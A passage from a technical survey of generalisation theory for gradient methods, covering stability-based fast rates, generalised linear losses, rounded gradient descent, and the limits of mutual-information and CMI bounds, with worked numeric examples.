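Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, carried this out. Call an algorithm γ_g-stable in gradients if replacing one example changes the gradient at any test point by at most γ_g. For a β-smooth loss, γ_g is at most β times the argument stability, which makes it of order βL/(λn) for a strongly convex ERM. Zhu and colleagues then bound the gap between the two gradients by order

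γ_g log n log(1/δ) + √(E_z‖∇f(w_S, z)‖² log(1/δ)/n) + L log(1/δ)/n.

For a non-negative loss, the self-bounding property replaces the expected squared gradient with 2βF(w_S), which equals 2βF(w°) plus 2β times the excess risk. Squaring the bound and applying the PL condition puts the excess risk on both sides again, and for large enough n the right-hand copy is small enough to absorb. With β, λ and L fixed, this leaves

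excess risk of order at most F(w°) log(1/δ)/n + (log n)² log²(1/δ)/n².

If F(w°) is of order 1/n, the rate is (log n)²/n². Earlier proofs of 1/n² rates used uniform convergence and needed n to grow with the dimension. This proof needs n ≥ 16(β/μ)² log(6/δ), which is about 10,200 examples for β/μ = 10 and δ = 0.01.

Projected GD with step size 1/β reaches the same rate in a number of steps proportional to log n. With β/μ = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, about 90 steps bring its optimisation term, (1 − μ/β)^(2T), below 1/n². For SGD, the result of Zhu and colleagues requires about n² steps, which is 100 million in this example, and their bound has a factor of (log n)⁴.

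Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen improved this result in three ways. They removed the factor (log n)², which is 85 for 10,000 examples. They also replaced the expected squared gradient with the variance of the gradient. If that variance is at most v₀ + v₁ times the excess risk, the noise term becomes v₀ log(1/δ)/(μn). Adding 1 to every loss raises F(w°) but leaves both v₀ and the learning problem unchanged. Third, the sample size only has to exceed order (v₁/μ) log(1/δ). For non-negative smooth losses, v₁ is at most 2β, so the required sample size grows with β/μ instead of (β/μ)².

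Low noise is necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a counterexample showing that no bound of order 1/n² can hold for all smooth strongly convex losses, even for the exact ERM. Estimating a mean shows why. Let the loss be ½(w − z)², where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best parameter is p, with F(w°) = p(1 − p)/2, and the ERM is the sample average. Its expected excess risk is half the variance of that average,

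p(1 − p)/(2n) = F(w°)/n.

For a fair coin and 10,000 examples, this is 0.0000125, which is of order 1/n. If p = 1/n, then F(w°) is about 1/(2n) and the same quantity is about 1/(2n²), or 0.000000005 for 10,000 examples. The first term of the upper bound is therefore tight, and so is the rate 1/n² when F(w°) is of order 1/n.

Without noise, the bound is loose if each example's loss is strongly convex. In that case, w° is the only minimiser of every loss, so a single example determines the best parameter and the ERM has zero excess risk. Assuming the PL condition only for the average loss allows less trivial noiseless problems, such as linear regression in which each example constrains the parameter in one direction.

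The table omits constants and treats L, β and the margin as fixed. The rows for strongly convex losses apply to the ERM, and the others apply to GD.

| Assumption | Upper bound | Lower bound | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, realisable, ηT ≤ n | 1/(ηT) | 1/(ηT) | yes |
| Smooth, realisable, ηT > n | 1/n + ηT/n² | 1/n | no |
| Separable, exponential tail | (log T)²(1/T + 1/n) | the same | up to logarithms in n; open for Lipschitz losses |
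| Separable, tail x^(−α) | T^(−α/(2+α)) + T^(2/(2+α))/n | the same | up to logarithms in n; open for Lipschitz losses |
| λ-strongly convex, λ ≥ 1/√n | 1/(λn) | 1/(λn) | yes |
| λ-strongly convex, λ < 1/√n | 1/(λn) | larger of 1/√n and 1/(λn^1.5) | no |
| Smooth, strongly convex with fixed λ | F(w°)/n + 1/n² | F(w°)/n | yes, if F(w°) is at least of order 1/n |

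## Can gradient descent generalise when it is not stable?

Uniform stability is a worst case over samples and test points, so when it is poor, an argument that averages over samples may still prove that the generalisation gap is small. No such argument can explain why one-pass SGD learns on nonsmooth losses, because SGD can learn at the optimal rate there even when the gap is constant. For full-batch GD, the gap is small but the stability bound fails to show it in at least two settings: losses that depend on a single inner product, and finite-precision arithmetic.

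### Generalised linear losses

A generalised linear loss depends on the parameter w only through one prediction w·x, so it can be written f(w, z) = ℓ(w·x, y). Here ℓ is convex and L-Lipschitz in the prediction, and ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The hinge, logistic and absolute losses have this form. The non-smooth losses on which GD overfits do not, because they take maxima over many coordinates or marked points.

Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, proved that GD without projection or a regulariser learns on every such loss, including those with kinks. It needs about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas general convex losses require order 1/ε⁴ steps. With 10,000 examples, that means about 10,000 steps and 100 million gradients, compared with the trillion gradients required by the stability bound.

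With η = 1/√T, the stability bound for losses with kinks is vacuous. GD may be more stable than the bound guarantees on generalised linear losses, since the known problems that attain the bound are not of this kind. The proof works either way because it uses uniform convergence, which holds for these losses in any dimension.

The linear loss w·x shows why. At a parameter w, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by w·(μ − x̄), where μ is the mean of x and x̄ is its sample average. The largest value of this difference over a ball of radius K around a point u is

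u·(μ − x̄) + K‖μ − x̄‖.

If u does not depend on the sample, the first term averages zero and the second averages at most K/√n. A 2002 theorem of Bartlett and Mendelson extends this to all generalised linear losses and bounds the expected largest gap by 2LK/√n, which depends on the ball's radius but not its position.

Projected GD stays in the unit ball, so its generalisation gap is at most 2L/√n for any step size and any number of steps. With T = n and η = 1/(L√n), its expected excess risk is at most 3L/√n. Without projection, the bound depends on how far its iterates can move.

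### Where to put the ball

Each step has length at most ηL, so GD ends within ηLT of the origin. With η = 1/(L√T) and T = n, this distance is √n, and setting K = √n makes the bound 2LK/√n vacuous. A shorter run stays in a smaller ball but has a larger optimisation error. Amir and colleagues show that the best compromise is T = √n, where both errors are of order L/n^(1/4). For 10,000 examples that is 0.1L, compared with the optimal 0.01L.

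Two one-dimensional problems rule out a better choice of η and T. On the loss Lw, GD moves a distance ηLT from the origin. On the flatter loss Lw/n^(1/4), it needs ηT of order n^(1/4)/L to get near the minimum. But in each problem every example has the same loss, so GD reaches the same point on every sample and the generalisation gap is zero, however far GD moves from the origin.

The proof therefore centres the ball on u_t, the point GD would reach after t steps on the population risk. This point depends on the distribution but not on the sample. Computing it would require knowing the distribution, but the algorithm does not need it because the ball appears only in the proof.

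Let δ_t be the distance between u_t and the actual iterate w_t. The argument for two neighbouring samples carries over almost unchanged and gives

δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² + 2ηe_tδ_t + 4η²L², where e_t = ‖∇F_S(u_t) − ∇F(u_t)‖.

For neighbouring samples, the gradient difference was at most 2L/n. Here e_t is the error of an average of n independent gradients at a point that does not depend on them, so its expectation is at most L/√n. It is important to compare the gradients at u_t, because w_t depends on the sample. After only two steps of GD, the empirical gradient at w_t can be far from the population gradient. Solving the recursion as before gives

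expected distance ≤ 2ηL√T + 2ηLT/√n.

With T = n and η = 1/(L√n), the distance is at most 4 on average. Multiplying it by 2L/√n bounds the gap by

4ηL²√(T/n) + 4ηL²T/n,

up to a logarithmic factor that comes from making the distance bound hold with high probability. For n = T = 10,000 and L = 1, this is 0.08. The second term is the same as in the stability bound, while the term due to kinks is smaller by a factor of order √n.

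The distance bound holds for every convex Lipschitz loss and is tight up to logarithmic factors. So even on the problems where GD overfits with these settings, its output lies within a constant distance of a fixed point that does not depend on the sample. But uniform convergence fails in the ball of that radius around the fixed point, and GD finds a solution there that generalises poorly.

A constant distance between runs on neighbouring samples would be much less useful, because it does not limit the gap or imply that the runs stay near any fixed point. For a fair coin z = ±1 with loss −Lzw, constant η and T = n, replacing one toss moves the unprojected output by at most 2ηL. But the output is typically at a distance of order ηL√n from the population run, which never leaves the origin.

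Without projection, the parameter and therefore the loss can be very large on an unlucky sample, which makes high-probability guarantees harder to prove. Amir and colleagues solve this by clipping each prediction to the range of the labels. For the hinge loss, clipping to [−1, 1] never increases the loss. The clipped predictor has excess risk of order log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ, again up to logarithmic factors.

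### GD with rounding

In Shin and Park's example from the first section, GD rounds each update to a multiple of Δ and has poor uniform stability but a small generalisation gap. To see how far apart the two can be, consider their loss −zLw with L = 1, η = Δ = 0.01, T = 100 and 10,001 examples, where each z is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The update before rounding is 0.01 times the fraction of ones. If the sample has 5,000 ones, the update is 0.0049995, which rounds to 0, and GD never moves. If it has 5,001 ones, the update is 0.0050005, which rounds to 0.01, and GD reaches 1 after 100 steps. Changing a single example therefore changes the loss at z = 1 by 1, half of its range on the interval [−1, 1]. Without rounding, the loss would change by only 0.0001.

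A particular example matters only if the other 10,000 contain exactly 5,000 ones, which has probability 0.008. Replacing it then contributes to the gap only if the example changes from 1 to 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected gap is therefore 0.002, which is 80 times the gap of exact GD but 500 times smaller than the uniform stability.

The general upper bound for two-valued data requires neither convexity nor smoothness. If p is the probability of a one and p̂ is the fraction of ones in the sample, then

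F(w) − F_S(w) = (p − p̂)(f(w, 1) − f(w, 0)).

A rounded step is at most twice as long as the exact step, so the run stays within 2ηLT of its starting point. The second bracket then changes by at most 4ηL²T over the run, and |p − p̂| is at most 1/(2√n) on average. The product of these two bounds is 2ηL²T/√n, which is 0.02 in the example.

This argument, uniform convergence over a ball around the starting point, was too weak for generalised linear losses. Here it gives the right order, because rounding sends about half of the samples to 0 and the rest to 1, and no single centre is close to both. For data with k possible values, the same calculation gives a bound of order ηL²T√(k/n), so it does not cover continuous data.

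A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a low excess risk. The population risk in the example is −w/2, which is lowest at w = 1, but GD stays at w = 0 on half of all samples. Its expected excess risk is 0.25, almost all of it from optimisation error.

Randomness can restore stability, because SGD draws the replaced example only once in n steps on average. In one dimension, a rounded step on a shared smooth loss never moves two grid points further apart, so γ is at most (2ηL + Δ)LT/n. In two or more dimensions, Shin and Park construct a smooth loss on which drawing the replaced example moves one run by a single grid cell, and rounding then makes every later step on a shared example move the runs a further Δ apart. For T ≤ n, γ then grows like T²/n.

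Stochastic rounding helps full-batch GD. It rounds up with probability equal to the remainder divided by Δ, so changing one example alters a rounded update only with probability of order 1/n. In the linear example, the expected output equals that of exact GD, and the gap falls to ηT/(4n) = 0.000025. However, stochastic rounding adds noise in every coordinate, and on some smooth problems the gap after a single step grows like d^(1/4)/n.

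### How much does the output reveal about the sample?

Information-theoretic bounds also average over samples, which makes them a natural alternative to uniform stability. They use the mutual information I between the output and the sample, which is zero if the two are independent and grows with how much the output reveals about the sample. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, prove the following version for L-Lipschitz convex losses on the unit ball:

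expected gap ≤ L√(2I/n).

This works well for rounded GD. In the example above, the output is either 0 or 1, so I is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. The bound is then 0.012, while the true gap is 0.002 and the uniform stability is 1.

With exact arithmetic, the output can encode the whole sample, so the mutual information I can be very large. Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed conditional mutual information (CMI) in 2020 to avoid this. In their setup, n pairs of examples are drawn, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides which member enters the training sample. The CMI is the mutual information between the output and the coin tosses, conditional on all 2n examples. It is at most n log 2, and the expected gap is at most L√(8·CMI/n).

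Haghifam and colleagues show that this bound can also be vacuous for GD. They set T = 2n² and η = 1/(n√(5n)), for which the stability bound gives the optimal rate of 1/√n. Their loss is close to the one that made GD overfit in 2021:

f(w, z) = Σ_i z(i)w(i)² + λ z·w + max{0, w(1), …, w(d)},

where z is a vector of d = (3/4)T·2^n random bits and λ is tiny. About 3T/4 coordinates are zero in the whole sample. GD lowers each of these by η and hardly moves the rest.

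The output is therefore within about η√T = 0.63/√n of the origin, where every example has zero loss. Since the loss is 4-Lipschitz, the gap is at most of order 1/√n. But one can recover every coin from the coordinates that moved. With high probability, there are at least T/2 = n² of these coordinates. The member of each pair that GD trained on is zero in all of them, while the other member is zero in all of them with probability at most 2^(−n²). The CMI is thus of order n, and the bound on the gap is a constant.

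Adding Gaussian noise to the output does not help. In so many dimensions, noise with a standard deviation above order 1/√d in each coordinate moves the output a constant distance and makes its loss too large. Smaller noise is far too weak to hide steps of size η. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

A stability argument proves that the generalisation gap is small, so the weakness comes from using information to measure generalisation, not from the gap itself or from taking the worst case over samples.

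### Every accurate learner reveals its sample

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that switching to another algorithm that learns equally well does not avoid large ordinary mutual information I. The example is estimating a mean with the loss ‖w − z‖², where each entry of z is ±1/√d. The generalisation gap at any w is 2w·(z̄ − E z), which is at most 2/√n on average in any dimension. Yet a learner with excess risk of order 1/√n must have I of at least order d/n^3.5 on some distribution, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed n, the information bound therefore becomes vacuous as d grows.

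Livni asked whether an algorithm with the optimal excess risk could have a conditional mutual information (CMI) below order √n. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that none can. For every learner with excess risk ε, there is a distribution in dimension of order n² log n on which the CMI is at least of order 1/ε². At the optimal ε = 1/√n, this lower bound is of order n, which is the largest order the CMI can have.

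Their loss is −w·z on the unit ball, where each entry of z is again ±1/√d. Suppose GD runs on this loss with fair random signs, n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ηT = 10. Its output w is then 10 z̄, which has length about 1. For a training example w·z is 0.1, and for a fresh example it is 0, give or take 0.001 in both cases. Anyone with the output can therefore tell which member of each pair GD trained on.

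This hardly affects generalisation. The training loss is about −0.1 and the population risk is 0, so the gap is about 0.1, and the stability bound 2ηT/n gives 0.2. The CMI is 100 log 2, so the information bound is √(8 log 2) = 2.4, which exceeds the range of the loss. CMI counts the examples one can recognise from the output, however little each affects the loss, whereas stability measures the size of that effect.

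If the signs were fair, a learner could always return zero and reveal nothing about its sample. The proof for all learners therefore gives the signs small unknown biases, of order ε. An accurate learner's output w must point roughly towards the vector of biases, which the learner can find only through the sample. The fingerprinting lemma, a result from research on privacy attacks, then implies, in effect, that the correlations w·(z_i − E z) between the output and the training examples add up to at least order 1/ε. Their squares add up to at most a constant, because the examples are nearly perpendicular. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correlation must be spread over at least order 1/ε² examples. Attias and colleagues turn this into an attack that identifies a constant fraction of the training set, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner uses the optimal number of examples.

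Training on fewer examples lowers the CMI but does not recover the 1/√n rate. A learner that trains on √n randomly chosen examples has a CMI of at most order √n, so the information bound on its gap is of order n^(−1/4), the same order as its excess risk. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while 1/√n is 0.01. The lower bound on CMI shows that no other learner gets a better guarantee this way. If the excess risk is ε, the information bound is at least of order 1/(ε√n), and the larger of ε and 1/(ε√n) is at least n^(−1/4).

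Two later papers modify the bounds to avoid these counterexamples. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) adds a random projection and lossy compression, and concludes that the limitations are not inherent to the CMI framework. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) combines information bounds with a stability-type argument, and its new information measure goes to zero with the risk. Its theorem for general accurate learners requires the optimisation error to go to zero as well, and the paper calls this result partial and preliminary. For smooth convex losses, the same technique recovers a stability-based rate of order 1/n for SGD.
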